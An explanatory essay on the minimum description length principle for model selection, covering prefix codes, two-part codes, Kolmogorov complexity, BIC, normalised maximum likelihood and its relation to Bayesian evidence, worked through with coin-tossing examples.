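# Minimum description length as a criterion for choosing models, and how the cost of a model is counted

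## What does it mean to judge a model by how well it compresses data?

The minimum description length (MDL) principle is a rule for choosing between statistical models. It favours the model that lets a sender transmit the data in the fewest bits, including the bits needed to transmit the model itself. Such a rule is useful because a more complicated model nearly always fits better, even when it predicts worse. For example, a degree-nine polynomial can fit any ten points exactly if their horizontal positions differ, but the curve usually swings about between the points and predicts an eleventh one badly. A cubic that misses every point by a little tends to predict better. Fit alone gives no reason to prefer the cubic, but description length does because the cubic has fewer coefficients to send.

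The rule relies on a link between finding a pattern in data and storing the data in less space. Peter Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* illustrates this with three strings of 10,000 binary digits. The first is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, and a one-line program can print it. The second comes from tossing a fair coin, and the shortest program that prints it almost certainly has to contain the whole string. In the third, roughly one digit in five is a 1, in no particular order, and this imbalance is enough to compress the string to about 7,200 bits.

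No compression method is likely to shorten a random string by much, because there are too few shorter strings to represent all the longer ones. There are 2^n strings of n binary digits but fewer than 2^(n−k) strings that are more than k digits shorter, so a method can shorten fewer than one string in 2^k by more than k bits. For k = 20, that is less than one in a million. So if someone chooses a description method before looking at the data and it then saves hundreds of bits, they have learned something about the data. The method has to be chosen first because anyone who has seen a string can invent a code in which the single digit 1 stands for it, and the saving then shows nothing about the data.

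### Codes and probabilities

A code gives each possible item its own string of bits, called a codeword. Senders usually send many items in a row, which makes some codes ambiguous. If a = 0, b = 10 and c = 01, a receiver who gets 010 cannot tell whether the sender meant a then b, or c then a. In a prefix code, no codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver can always tell where each one ends without separators. Here is a prefix code for four symbols, with a probability for each.

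| Symbol | Probability | Codeword | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 1/4 | 10 | 2 |
| c | 1/8 | 110 | 3 |
| d | 1/8 | 111 | 3 |

A prefix code can have only a limited number of short codewords. By the Kraft inequality, if each codeword of length L counts as 2^(−L), the total over all codewords is at most 1. If a fair coin is tossed repeatedly and the results are written down as bits, the chance that the sequence begins with a particular codeword of length L is 2^(−L). Since no codeword is the beginning of another, the sequence can begin with at most one of them, so these chances cannot add up to more than 1. In the table they add up to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1, so giving d a two-bit codeword would require lengthening some other codeword.

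Conversely, for any list of lengths that satisfies the inequality, some prefix code has those lengths. This makes codes and probability distributions interchangeable. Given a code, we can treat 2^(−L) as the probability of an item whose codeword has length L. Given probabilities, there is a code in which an item of probability p takes −log₂ p bits, rounded up to a whole number. Halving the probability adds one bit. The rounding hardly matters, since a sender can encode an entire data set as one item and lose at most one bit overall. Grünwald ignores the rounding and allows fractional lengths, so an event of probability 0.9 takes about 0.15 bits.

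The code that matches the true probabilities is the shortest on average. If the four symbols occur as often as in the table, the code averages 1.75 bits per symbol, against 2 bits for a plain code that gives every symbol two digits. If all four are equally common, the same code averages 2.25 bits and the plain one is better. The 7,200 bits for Grünwald's third string come from the same arithmetic. At a probability of 1/5, each 1 takes 2.32 bits, and each 0 takes 0.32. With four 0s to every 1, the average is 0.722 bits per digit, or 7,219 bits for the whole string. This code may describe the string well even if nothing like a biased coin produced it, so using the code doesn't require believing that one did.

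### A training loss is a code length

People who train neural networks to classify images or predict text usually minimise cross-entropy. For each example, they compute minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer, and the loss is the average of these numbers. By the rule above, each number is the length of the codeword for the correct answer, so their sum is the number of bits needed to send all the answers.

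To send text using a language model, the sender and receiver would need identical copies of the network. Both run it on the text so far and get the same probabilities for the next word, from which they build the same code. The sender transmits one codeword, the receiver decodes it and adds the word to the text, and they repeat. Training software generally uses natural logarithms, so a reported loss of 2 per word is 2 ÷ ln 2, or about 2.9 bits. For an image classifier, the bits encode only the labels, assuming the receiver already has the pictures.

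Squared error fits the same scheme with one extra assumption. A polynomial alone assigns no probabilities, so it defines no code for the data. If the statistician assumes that measurements are normally distributed around the curve with a fixed width, minus the log-probability of a measurement is a constant plus a multiple of its squared distance from the curve. Least-squares fitting then finds the curve that lets the data be encoded in the fewest bits. In general, as Grünwald points out, the code length of the data under a model equals minus the log-likelihood, which statisticians already used as their usual measure of fit.

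All of this takes for granted that the receiver has the model. Someone has to send that too.

### The two-part code

A two-part code does so explicitly. The sender first transmits a model with its parameters, then the data encoded with the help of that model, and the score is the sum:

L(model) + L(data given model)

Here, a model class is a family, such as all polynomials of degree two, and a model is one member of it. Grünwald calls the family a "model" and the member a "hypothesis".

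Minimising either term alone gives absurd answers, as Grünwald's third string shows. Suppose exactly 2,000 of its 10,000 digits are 1s, and we compare three ways to send it. The biased coin needs one parameter, the number of 1s, which is a whole number between 0 and 10,000. A fixed-length code sends this parameter in log₂ 10,001 = 13.3 bits, though a coarser code would use fewer. Identifying which of the three methods is in use takes a couple of bits, which hardly affect the comparison.

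| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess: every digit is 50/50 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Biased coin | 13 | 7,219 | 7,233 |
| Lookup table: a copy of the string | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

The uniform guess wins if we count only the model term, although it has learned nothing. Counting only the data term favours the lookup table, which has also learned nothing because it just moves the whole string from the second part of the message to the first. Other models can act as lookup tables too. Grünwald's running example is the Markov chain, which predicts each digit from the k digits before it. If a statistician can choose any k and looks only at fit, the winner is typically a chain with k = n−1, where n is the length of the data. That chain has memorised the string and gives it probability 1.

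Grünwald defends this preference for short models against critics who ask why anyone should favour a simple model of a complicated world. He describes MDL as a strategy for learning from limited data, not a claim that the world is simple. Suppose that the true curve is exponential and the candidates are all polynomials, so that every candidate is wrong. With a handful of points, MDL picks a low degree. As points accumulate, extra coefficients begin to save more bits in encoding the data than it takes to encode the coefficients, so the chosen degree rises and the fitted curve converges on the exponential. This is a good defence, but it assumes that the model term assigns a sensible number of bits to each coefficient when data are scarce.

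### From shortest programs to MDL

Scoring an explanation by its length is older than the name MDL. Ray Solomonoff wanted a general theory of how to predict the continuation of a sequence, and in 1960 he proposed giving a sequence the probability 2^(−n) if its shortest binary description has n digits (Gács and Vitányi, 2011, *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*). Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, based such probabilities on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer, print the sequence. Kolmogorov (1968), in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, first published in Russian in 1965, independently arrived at the same measure while looking for a way to define the information in a single object. The length of the shortest program that prints a string and then halts is now called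 the string's Kolmogorov complexity.

A more practical line of work began with a problem in taxonomy. Scientists had many procedures for sorting specimens into classes, but the procedures disagreed and there was no objective standard for choosing between them. Wallace and Boulton (1968), in *An information measure for classification*, proposed that the best classification is the one that gives the shortest record of all the measurements. Their message first describes each class, then lists each specimen's class and its measurements, in a code suited to that class. They noticed that the part about individual specimens keeps getting shorter as the number of classes grows, so its length alone can't determine how many classes there are. Counting the class descriptions as well limits the number of classes, because each added class must also be described. Wallace developed the approach over the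 following decades under the name minimum message length.

The name MDL comes from Jorma Rissanen, an information theorist at IBM. Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, observed that the number of digits needed to write down a time series depends on the assumed model, and that minimising this number yields both the model's structure and its parameter values. Accounts differ on whose work influenced him. According to Gács and Vitányi, he traced his invention to Solomonoff's work. Grünwald writes that Rissanen did not know of Solomonoff at the time, drew on Kolmogorov and on the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, and had seen Wallace's papers but worked mostly independently of them.

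### Why not simply use the shortest program?

Two obstacles rule out Kolmogorov complexity as the score, though it looks ideal. A program can express any regularity that a computer can exploit, and it combines the model and the data in one description.

No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, meaning the length of the shortest program that prints it. Suppose one existed and was a million bits long. A programmer could add a few lines that run through all strings in order and print the first with a complexity above two million bits. The new program would be barely more than a million bits long, yet it would print a string that no program shorter than two million bits can print. This is a contradiction, so the original program cannot exist. Any compressor still gives an upper limit on a string's complexity, but no general method can tell when that limit is tight. Kolmogorov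 also objected that some short programs would need "computations of a thoroughly unreal duration" to produce their output.

The other obstacle is the choice of programming language. A program in one language will run in another if the programmer puts an interpreter in front of it, so the shortest descriptions in any two general-purpose languages differ in length by at most a constant, roughly the length of the interpreter, which does not depend on the data. Kolmogorov guessed that reasonable languages would differ by "hundreds of bits" rather than tens of thousands, a negligible difference for a text as long as *War and Peace*. He meant the theorem for amounts of information much larger than the constant, and he doubted that anyone could eliminate it without an arbitrary choice.

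For small data sets, the constant can determine whether a string counts as regular or random. Suppose one language has a built-in command for the binary digits of π, and another needs a 300-bit program to produce them. The first 100 digits have a very short description in the first language, so they count as highly regular. In the second, the shortest description is a copy of the digits, so they count as random. A million digits would count as regular in both languages. With 100, the result depends on what the language's designer happened to include, and much scientific data is closer in size to 100 bits than to a million.

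Practical MDL therefore replaces general-purpose programming languages with narrower codes, such as those based on polynomials or Markov chains, in which a statistician can find the shortest description. These codes cannot capture some regularities. For example, a code based on biased coins cannot compress the digits of π, even though a short program can generate them.

### The term that someone has to choose

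Statisticians agree about how to count the data term. A model that assigns the data probability p should encode them in −log₂ p bits, and Grünwald shows what goes wrong with other code lengths. Suppose a statistician uses other lengths to encode data under a model H. Those lengths match a different distribution, H′. If H′ generates the data, the code labeled H is the ideal one for them, so the statistician can keep choosing H, the wrong model, no matter how much data comes in.

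The length of the model term is not fixed in any such way. Consider 10,000 coin tosses with 5,080 heads, and two codes for the coin's bias. The first, used above, uses 13.3 bits for every possible bias. The second uses one bit for a fair coin, on the grounds that most coins are fair, and 14.3 bits for any other bias. Describing the tosses takes 9,998.2 bits with a bias of 0.508 and 10,000 bits with a fair coin. Under the first code, the totals are 10,011.4 bits for the biased coin and 10,013.3 for the fair one, so the biased coin is chosen. Under the second, they are 10,012.4 and 10,001, so the fair coin is chosen. The two codes lead to different choices for the same tosses, although both satisfy the Kraft inequality. The data are ambiguous, since a fair coin strays this far from an even split about one time in nine.

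The Kraft inequality prevents any code from giving every model a short codeword. It also turns a code for models into a probability distribution over them, so choosing a code resembles choosing a prior in Bayesian statistics. Grünwald reports that for many kinds of model, including Markov chains, any code will eventually lead to the true model if that model is among the candidates, its codeword has finite length, and the code stays the same as the data grow. If the code may change with the sample size, a statistician can always pick one that gives equal-length codewords to chains long enough to memorise the data. The choice then depends only on the data term, and overfitting returns. Even with a fixed code, reaching the true model can take a lot of data, and how much depends on the code.

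With coins, the dispute is over about 13 bits in 10,000, but a neural network can take far more bits to describe than the data. Under the most literal code, a network with a million weights at 32 bits each takes 32 million bits. Sixty thousand image labels with ten possible values take about 200,000 bits with no model at all. By that count, a uniform guess beats every such network, even one that labels new images almost perfectly. This is a reason to suspect the literal code before the network.

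## How many bits does one parameter need?

The 32 bits per weight in that count come from how computers store numbers, not from the data. A one-parameter example is enough to work out a better figure. Suppose someone tosses a coin 1,000 times and gets 600 heads. A fair-coin model has no parameter to send and encodes the tosses in exactly 1,000 bits. A model with bias 0.6 encodes them in 971 bits, saving 29, so its total description is shorter only if the sender can state the bias in fewer than 29 bits.

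Suppose 1,000 tosses of a coin give 600 heads. Encoding them takes 1,000 bits if the model is a fair coin and 971 bits if it is a coin with a bias of 0.6, but the sender must also transmit the bias. Writing it as a 32-bit number brings the total to 1,003 bits, so the fair coin is chosen. This is a bad choice, because a fair coin gives a split this uneven less than once in a billion attempts. Now suppose the sender and receiver agree beforehand on 32 evenly spaced biases, 1/64, 3/64 and so on up to 63/64. Naming one of them takes 5 bits. The closest to 0.6 is 39/64, about 0.609, and with that bias the tosses take 971.2 bits. The total is 976.2 bits, almost 24 fewer than with the fair coin.

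The number of bits used to encode the parameter also determines how much evidence it takes to choose the biased coin over the fair one. At 32 bits, the biased coin needs at least 605 heads. On the grid it needs at least 542, and a fair coin lands that far from an even split about one time in a hundred.

### Why half of log₂ n

Rounding the bias makes the code fit the tosses slightly worse. If the sender uses a bias that is off by a small amount ε, the tosses take about

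n ε² / (2 θ(1 − θ) ln 2)

extra bits, where θ is the fraction of heads. The error enters as a square, so doubling the number of biases on the grid cuts the loss to about a quarter, and it always adds exactly one bit to the price of naming a bias. The table gives the worst rounding loss on several grids when the fraction of heads is near 0.6.

| Biases on the grid | Bits to name one | Worst rounding loss, in bits | Sum |
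|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| 16 | 4 | 2.9 | 6.9 |
| 32 | 5 | 0.7 | 5.7 |
| 64 | 6 | 0.2 | 6.2 |
| 1,024 | 10 | less than 0.01 | 10.0 |
| 2³² | 32 | practically 0 | 32 |

The sum is smallest when the spacing is 2√(θ(1 − θ)/n), which is twice the standard deviation of the fraction of heads. The standard deviation measures how much that fraction typically varies from one run of n tosses to the next. Unless the coin is very lopsided, the spacing is close to 1/√n, so the best grid has about √n biases, and naming one takes log₂ √n = ½ log₂ n bits.

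The standard deviation appears because it measures how precisely the tosses determine the coin's bias. A coin with bias 0.6 typically gives between 585 and 615 heads in 1,000 tosses, so the data can't distinguish 0.600 from 0.605, and any bits used to encode that difference would record only chance variation. The 13.3 bits counted earlier for the bias of a coin tossed 10,000 times came from giving every possible number of heads its own codeword. Grünwald points out that this is finer than necessary. A spacing of about 1/√n reduces the count to 6.6 bits.

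The number of bits a parameter needs grows slowly with the amount of data, because each extra bit of precision takes four times as many tosses to justify. A million tosses justify 10 bits, and 32 bits would take 2⁶⁴ tosses, about 18 billion billion.

If a model class has k parameters and the sender states each to this precision, the score is

−log₂ p(data given the best-fitting parameters) + (k/2) log₂ n

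This is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which software usually reports in natural logarithms and multiplied by two. Rissanen and the statistician Gideon Schwarz both proposed it in 1978, according to de Rooij and Grünwald's *An Empirical Study of MDL Model Selection with Infinite Parametric Complexity* (2018). Schwarz derived it as an approximation to a Bayesian quantity, hence the name, and Rissanen gave it up in the mid-1980s for more exact code lengths. For the 600 heads, the criterion gives 975.9 bits.

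BIC leaves out everything that does not grow with n, including the rounding loss. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, show that for well-behaved classes all the standard MDL codes have an overhead of at most (k/2) log n plus a constant, though for some codes this bound holds only on average. The details of the grid therefore affect only the constant, which can amount to several bits.

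### Regret and the best worst case

An evenly spaced grid works less well when all 1,000 tosses land heads than when 600 do. A coin with bias 1 would encode 1,000 heads in 0 bits, but the highest bias on the grid is 63/64, so the tosses take 22.7 bits and the whole message takes 27.7. A code's regret is the number of extra bits it uses compared with the best member of the class, chosen in hindsight. The grid's regret is 5.3 bits for 600 heads and 27.7 for 1,000.

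Since the sender has to settle on a code before seeing the data, one sensible aim is to make the largest regret over all possible data sets as small as possible. Zero regret is unattainable, even for two tosses. In hindsight, a coin with bias 1 gives two heads a probability of 1, a coin with bias 0 does the same for two tails, and a fair coin gives 1/4 to each mixed result. These four numbers add up to 2.5, so a code with the matching lengths would violate the Kraft inequality. Dividing each number by 2.5 gives a proper set of probabilities:

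| Tosses | Best probability in hindsight | After dividing by 2.5 | Best length in hindsight | New length | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| HT | 1/4 | 0.1 | 2 | 3.32 | 1.32 |
| TH | 1/4 | 0.1 | 2 | 3.32 | 1.32 |
| TT | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.32 | 1.32 |

This is the normalised maximum likelihood (NML) code, which Shtarkov introduced in 1987. Its regret on every data set is the logarithm of the total that the sender divided by. No other code has a smaller worst-case regret. Each code's probabilities add up to 1, so any code that differs from NML must give at least one data set a lower probability than NML does, and its regret on that data set is larger.

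For 1,000 tosses, the total runs over all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, but strings with the same number of heads h contribute equally, which leaves a sum of 1,001 terms:

Σ C(1000, h) (h/1000)^h (1 − h/1000)^(1000−h) = 40.3

Here C(1000, h) is the number of strings with h heads. The regret is log₂ 40.3, or 5.3 bits, and the string with 600 heads takes 976.3 bits in total. That is slightly more than with the grid, which happened to include a bias close to 0.6. But the run of 1,000 heads also takes only 5.3 bits under NML, compared with 27.7 on the grid.

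Grünwald calls the comparison of classes by their NML lengths refined MDL. A class's NML length is the code length of the data under its best-fitting member plus the logarithm of the total, which he calls the class's parametric complexity. The complexity depends on the class and on n but not on the observed data. No one has to choose a code for the parameter, and describing a coin by its odds instead of its bias doesn't change the length, because the total is computed only from the probabilities of data sets. This resolves the case of 5,080 heads in 10,000 tosses, in which two codes for the bias led to opposite choices. The fair coin is chosen because its code length is 10,000 bits, compared with about 10,005 for the class of all coins.

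Grünwald also interprets the total as the number of members of the class that the data can distinguish. For nine coins with biases 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, the total after one toss is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, because the best-fitting coin gives either result a probability of 0.9. With more tosses, mistaking one coin for another becomes less likely, and the total approaches 9. By this interpretation, 1,000 tosses can distinguish about 40 of the infinitely many possible coins.

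### Equal numbers of parameters, unequal costs

It is rarely practical to sum over every possible data set. For large n, Rissanen (1996) derived an approximation to the parametric complexity, given here in bits:

(k/2) log₂(n/2π) + log₂ ∫ √det I(θ) dθ

I(θ) is the Fisher information, which measures how quickly the fit deteriorates on average as the parameter moves away from the value θ that generated the data. With several parameters it is a matrix, and det is its determinant. Where the Fisher information is high, the data are enough to distinguish parameter values that lie close together. For a coin with bias θ it equals 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which is 4 at a bias of 0.5 and about 101 at 0.01. The density of distinguishable coins is proportional to its square root, which is 2 at 0.5 and about 10 at 0.01, so they are about five times as dense near 0.01. This is why the evenly spaced grid did so badly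 on 1,000 heads.

For the coin, the integral is π. With n = 1,000, the first term is 3.66 bits and the second is 1.65 bits. Their total is 5.31 bits, compared with 5.33 for the exact sum. In general, the coin's complexity is about ½ log₂(nπ/2) bits. Grünwald's tutorial gives a figure about 3 bits lower because it mistakenly uses θ(1 − θ) for the Fisher information instead of its reciprocal.

Only the first term depends on the number of parameters. The second depends on what the parameters do, so two classes with the same number of parameters can differ in complexity. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, compared two theories of how people value lotteries. In Expected Utility, both parameters help to bend the curve that translates money into satisfaction, so their effects overlap. In Dual Theory, people distort the probabilities, and one parameter sets the curvature of the distortion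 while the other sets its height. Dual Theory can therefore fit many more patterns of answers. For an experiment with 50 lotteries, the complexity is 2.7 bits for Expected Utility and 7.4 bits for Dual Theory, so MDL selects Dual Theory only if it makes the data more than about 25 times as probable as Expected Utility does.

Cueva simulated 10,000 data sets from each theory and counted how often various criteria picked the right one. For data from Dual Theory, all of them were right about 99% of the time. For data from Expected Utility, BIC and Akaike's criterion (AIC), which adds a fixed penalty per parameter, were each right 48% of the time. Cross-validation, which tests predictions on data held back from the fitting, was right 68% of the time, and MDL 99%. Both theories have two parameters, so BIC and AIC simply pick the better fit, and the more flexible Dual Theory often fits noisy data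 from Expected Utility better than Expected Utility does. The setting was favourable because one of the two candidates had always generated the data, but the gap still shows that counting parameters can miss important differences in flexibility.

Complexity also depends on the experiment. Cueva found that if the lotteries' payoffs barely vary, changing the curve for money has little effect on the predicted answers, and theories built on that curve become less complex. A parameter whose effect is hard to detect in the data needs few bits, even though it still counts as a full parameter in BIC.

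### Where the approximation misleads

The Fisher term does not grow with n, whereas the advantage of a better-fitting class usually does, so the term matters most in small samples, where the approximation is least reliable. What counts as small depends on the class. For coins with a bias between 0.49 and 0.51, the integral is 0.04, and the formula gives a complexity of −1 bit for 1,000 tosses. The exact value is about 0.6 bits. The complexity can't be negative, because the class contains the fair coin, which has a complexity of 0 on its own, and adding members to a class can never reduce its complexity. The formula assumes that the best-fitting bias falls well inside the permitted range, but with 1,000 tosses the fraction of heads often falls outside a range this narrow. The formula ranks the class as more complex than the fair coin only after about 3,900 tosses.

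Heck, Moshagen and Erdfelder (2014), in *Model selection by minimum description length*, found the same reversal in models that psychologists use. One is a model of memory experiments in which people judge whether they have seen an item before and where it came from. A simpler version sets two of its probabilities equal. In the most favourable experimental design, the formula's penalty is larger for the simpler version than for the full one until there are 292 observations. The full version always fits at least as well, so below that number the criterion selects it whatever the data are. A published data set analysed with these models has 240 observations per group. For a second pair of models, the threshold is at least 2,568 observations, and three published experiments had 1,920 each.

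Passing the threshold guarantees only that the formula ranks the classes correctly. For one model of decision making, Heck and colleagues found that the formula's value was still well below the exact complexity at the largest sample they computed. Neither the exact NML sum nor BIC ever reverses the ranking of a class and a larger class that contains it. BIC avoids this because its penalty always rises with the number of parameters, but it ignores the differences in flexibility that the Fisher term was meant to capture.

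The approximation is also generally valid only if the number of parameters, k, is much smaller than n, according to work by Foster and Stine that Grünwald cites. Neural networks often have more weights than training examples. For a network with a million weights trained on 60,000 examples, the half-logarithm would assign 7.9 bits to each weight, or 7.9 million bits in total, far more than the 200,000 bits needed to encode the labels without a model. The rule can fail for such networks because many of the weights may not count as full parameters.

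### When the complexity is infinite

For many common classes, the total has no finite value. Suppose that measurements follow a normal distribution with a known standard deviation σ and an unknown mean. Wherever the measurements happen to fall, some mean fits them well, and there is no limit to where they might fall. The total is infinite, so there is nothing to divide by and the NML code does not exist. If the sender and receiver agree that the average lies between −K and K, the complexity becomes

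log₂(2K/σ) + ½ log₂(n/2π)

For 1,000 measurements with σ = 1, that is 8.0 bits if K is 10 and 14.6 bits if K is 1,000. Doubling K always adds one bit, and the class itself provides no basis for choosing K.

The limit can determine which class wins. De Rooij and Grünwald studied two distributions for counts, the Poisson and the geometric, each of which has one parameter, its mean. Without a limit on the mean, both complexities are infinite. If the mean can be at most 10, the Fisher term is 0.8 bits larger for the Poisson. The difference is 1.7 bits with a limit of 100 and 2.9 bits with a limit of 1,000, and it keeps growing as the limit rises. Some correction is necessary, because in simulations, picking whichever class fits better, which is what BIC does here, mistook geometric data for Poisson data about four times as often as the reverse when the mean was 4, and about twenty times as often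 when it was 16. But fixed limits of 10, 100 and 1,000 gave results ranging from good to very bad. By setting the limit high enough, a statistician could tilt the comparison towards the geometric distribution by any amount.

One remedy is to first send a rough value of the limit K, such as the next power of two, and then use the NML code for that range. Grünwald shows that the message is only a little longer than if the right range were known in advance, though this method gives slightly shorter codes to data with means near zero. Rissanen instead treated K as another parameter and normalised a second time. This is more elegant, but the code length of the same measurements then depends on where the scale has its zero. For the Poisson and geometric distributions the total is still infinite after the second normalisation, and de Rooij and Grünwald did not manage to normalise a third time.

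Another approach uses the first observation to set the scale. The sender encodes it with the same code for every model class, and both sides then use it to judge which parameter values are plausible for the remaining data. In de Rooij and Grünwald's tests, a Bayesian version of this approach was the most dependable method, and sending the range first also did reasonably well. NML is chosen because it minimises worst-case regret, but that criterion cannot separate codes when the regret is infinite for all of them. De Rooij and Grünwald end by asking what a code should optimise instead.

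The same difficulty arises when the list of classes is infinite. If every Markov chain with rational probabilities is its own class, each class has one member and a complexity of 0, so NML picks a chain that reproduces the data exactly. To prevent this, Grünwald adds the bits needed to identify the class, for example 2 log₂ j + 1 bits for the j-th class on the list. No code can give infinitely many classes the same codelength, so the choice of order favours some classes over others.

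Grünwald and Roos bring most of these remedies into one framework. They multiply the probability that each member gives the data by a weight that depends on its parameters, then maximise and normalise as before. With suitable weights the total is finite. They call the weights a luckiness function, because a user whose data suit the heavily weighted parameters is lucky and has a regret of fewer bits. By default they use equal weights if those give a finite total, and otherwise weights based on the first few observations. This leaves the user less freedom than choosing an arbitrary code, but someone still has to decide how many observations to set aside, and the weights often contain a subjective element. When the weights form a probability distribution over the parameters, the member with the highest weighted probability is also the one that a Bayesian with those weights as a prior would call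 most probable after seeing the data. Grünwald and Roos still distinguish the two, because a Bayesian chooses a prior to reflect a belief about which parameters are likely, whereas a user may choose a luckiness function only in the hope that some parameters will predict well from little data.

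## Is the shortest description the same as the highest Bayesian evidence?

A Bayesian can use a prior without ever picking out the most probable parameter. For 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, the Bayesian works out how probable those tosses are under each possible bias and averages the results, weighting each bias by its prior. The average is the Bayesian evidence for the model class, also called the marginal likelihood:

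p(data) = ∫ p(data given θ) w(θ) dθ

Here w(θ) is the prior density at θ. If two classes were equally probable before seeing the data, the one with higher evidence is more probable afterwards.

The evidence also defines a code. For any one bias, the probabilities of all possible data sets add up to 1. The evidence is a weighted average of these probabilities over the biases, so it also adds up to 1 across all data sets. By the Kraft inequality, some prefix code then encodes each data set in −log₂ p(data) bits, ignoring rounding, where p(data) is the evidence. The class with the highest evidence therefore gives the data the shortest code of this kind. Grünwald and Roos treat this code as one of several that MDL can use, alongside NML and the two-part code.

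Description length can also account for unequal prior odds. A class with a prior probability of 1/8 adds three bits, the length needed to name it. Without these bits, a hypothesis that simply repeats the data could win on evidence alone. The physicist David MacKay describes such a hypothesis in *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992). His "Sure Thing" hypothesis is that the data will be exactly what occurred. Its evidence is 1, the highest possible, but its prior probability has to be tiny because it belongs to an immense family of similar hypotheses, one for each possible data set. It is equivalent to the lookup table, except that the table's length is counted in the prior.

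### Two priors for one coin

With a uniform prior on the bias, the integral for 600 heads is exactly 1/(1001 × C(1000, 600)). This corresponds to a code in which the sender first states the number of heads, which takes log₂ 1,001 = 10.0 bits because all 1,001 values are equally probable. The sender then states which of the strings with 600 heads occurred, which takes 965.7 bits. The total is 975.6 bits, slightly less than the two-part code on 32 biases (976.2) or NML (976.3).

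The two-part code is longer because it reserves a codeword for the same tosses under each of the 32 biases, though the sender needs only one. The sender names the bias 39/64, but could have sent the same tosses using 37/64 and about one more bit. Adding up the probabilities for all 32 biases, instead of keeping only the largest, reduces the length to 975.6 bits.

The comparison with NML depends on the data. The table gives the regret, in bits, of three codes for 1,000 coin tosses. The second code uses Jeffreys' prior, whose density at each bias is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information. The prior therefore gives equal weight to ranges of bias that contain the same number of distinguishable coins. For a coin with bias θ, the density is 1/(π√(θ(1 − θ))), which is lowest at θ = 0.5 and rises steeply as θ approaches 0 or 1.

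| Heads | Uniform prior | Jeffreys' prior | NML |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 600 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 950 | 5.9 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 5.3 |

The uniform prior gives a shorter description than NML when between about 11% and 89% of the tosses are heads, and a longer one otherwise. Jeffreys' prior gives nearly the same length as NML unless almost all the tosses land the same way, and for 600 heads both come to 976.3 bits. Jeffreys proposed this prior for cases where nothing useful is known about the parameter. The evidence under it is the same whether the coin is described by its odds or its bias.

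### The Occam factor

A general formula shows where these numbers come from. When there are plenty of data, the product p(data given θ) w(θ) usually has a single sharp peak near the best-fitting parameter θ̂. Close to the peak, the logarithm of the product is almost a parabola, so the product itself has the shape of a normal curve. If the standard deviation of that curve is s, the area under it is its height times √(2π) s. Hence

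evidence ≈ p(data given θ̂) × w(θ̂) √(2π) s

This step is the Laplace approximation. MacKay calls everything after the multiplication sign the Occam factor. If the prior is uniform over a range of width R, the Occam factor is √(2π) s / R, roughly the fraction of the range that remains plausible given the data.

For the coin, s is √(0.6 × 0.4/1000), or 0.0155, and R is 1, so the Occam factor is 0.039, or about 1/26. In MacKay's reading, the class behaves like 26 separate submodels, of which only one remains after the data are seen. Naming one of 26 takes 4.7 bits, which agrees with the exact calculation and is the length needed to state the bias to a useful precision. The intervals here are about two and a half standard deviations wide, compared with a spacing of two for the best grid in the two-part code.

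A parameter adds a lot to the description length when the prior allowed a wide range for it and the data narrowed that range a lot. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) gives the orbit of Mercury as an example. In the early twentieth century, astronomers tried to explain its irregularities by an unseen planet, orbital debris or a modified law of gravity. These explanations could have fit many other orbits, so they spread their probability over all of them. General relativity allowed few orbits, including Mercury's, so its evidence is much higher even if a rival can match the same observations.

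With k parameters, the width of the peak becomes a volume. For large n the description length is approximately

−log₂ p(data given θ̂) + (k/2) log₂(n/2π) + log₂ √det I(θ̂) − log₂ w(θ̂)

The first two terms also appear in the NML length under Rissanen's approximation. After them, NML has the logarithm of the integral of √det I over all parameters, while the evidence has √det I at the best fit divided by the prior density there. Subtracting the NML length from the evidence length leaves

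log₂ (Jeffreys' density at θ̂ / prior density at θ̂)

For 600 heads, Jeffreys' density is 0.65 and the uniform density is 1, so the uniform prior saves 0.62 bits. With Jeffreys' prior the difference is zero whatever the best fit is, so the Bayesian code and NML agree for large samples, provided the best fit stays away from the edge of the permitted range. With all heads, the best fit is a bias of 1, which is at the edge, and the code based on Jeffreys' prior is about half a bit longer than the NML code, however many tosses there are.

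Some models have many equally good posterior peaks. If a neural network has a layer of 100 hidden units, relabelling the units gives 100! settings of the weights that compute the same function. MacKay's rule is to multiply the evidence from one peak by the number of equivalent peaks. Here that shortens the description by 525 bits, because the description doesn't have to specify which of the equivalent settings is used.

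### Evidence as a series of predictions

The probability of a sequence is the probability of its first item, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. This chain rule applies to the evidence as well:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ given x₁) × … × p(xₙ given x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the predicted probability of one item, computed from the prior updated on the earlier items. Taking −log₂ turns the product into a sum, so the description length is the total number of bits needed to encode the items when each is predicted from those before it.

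With a uniform prior on a coin's bias, the probability of heads after m tosses with h heads is (h + 1)/(m + 2), which is known as Laplace's rule. Under this rule, the sequence heads, heads, tails has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and heads, tails, heads has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12. Multiplying the 1,000 predictions for a string with 600 heads gives 600! × 400!/1001!, the same number as the integral. Jeffreys' prior leads to the same rule, but with half a head and half a tail added instead of one of each.

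This scheme does not send the bias, but not knowing it still lengthens the code, because the early predictions are based on little data and are poor. If heads come up steadily six times in ten, the regret is 1.5 bits after 10 tosses, 3.0 after 100 and 4.7 after 1,000. Nearly two thirds of the regret over 1,000 tosses therefore comes from the first 100.

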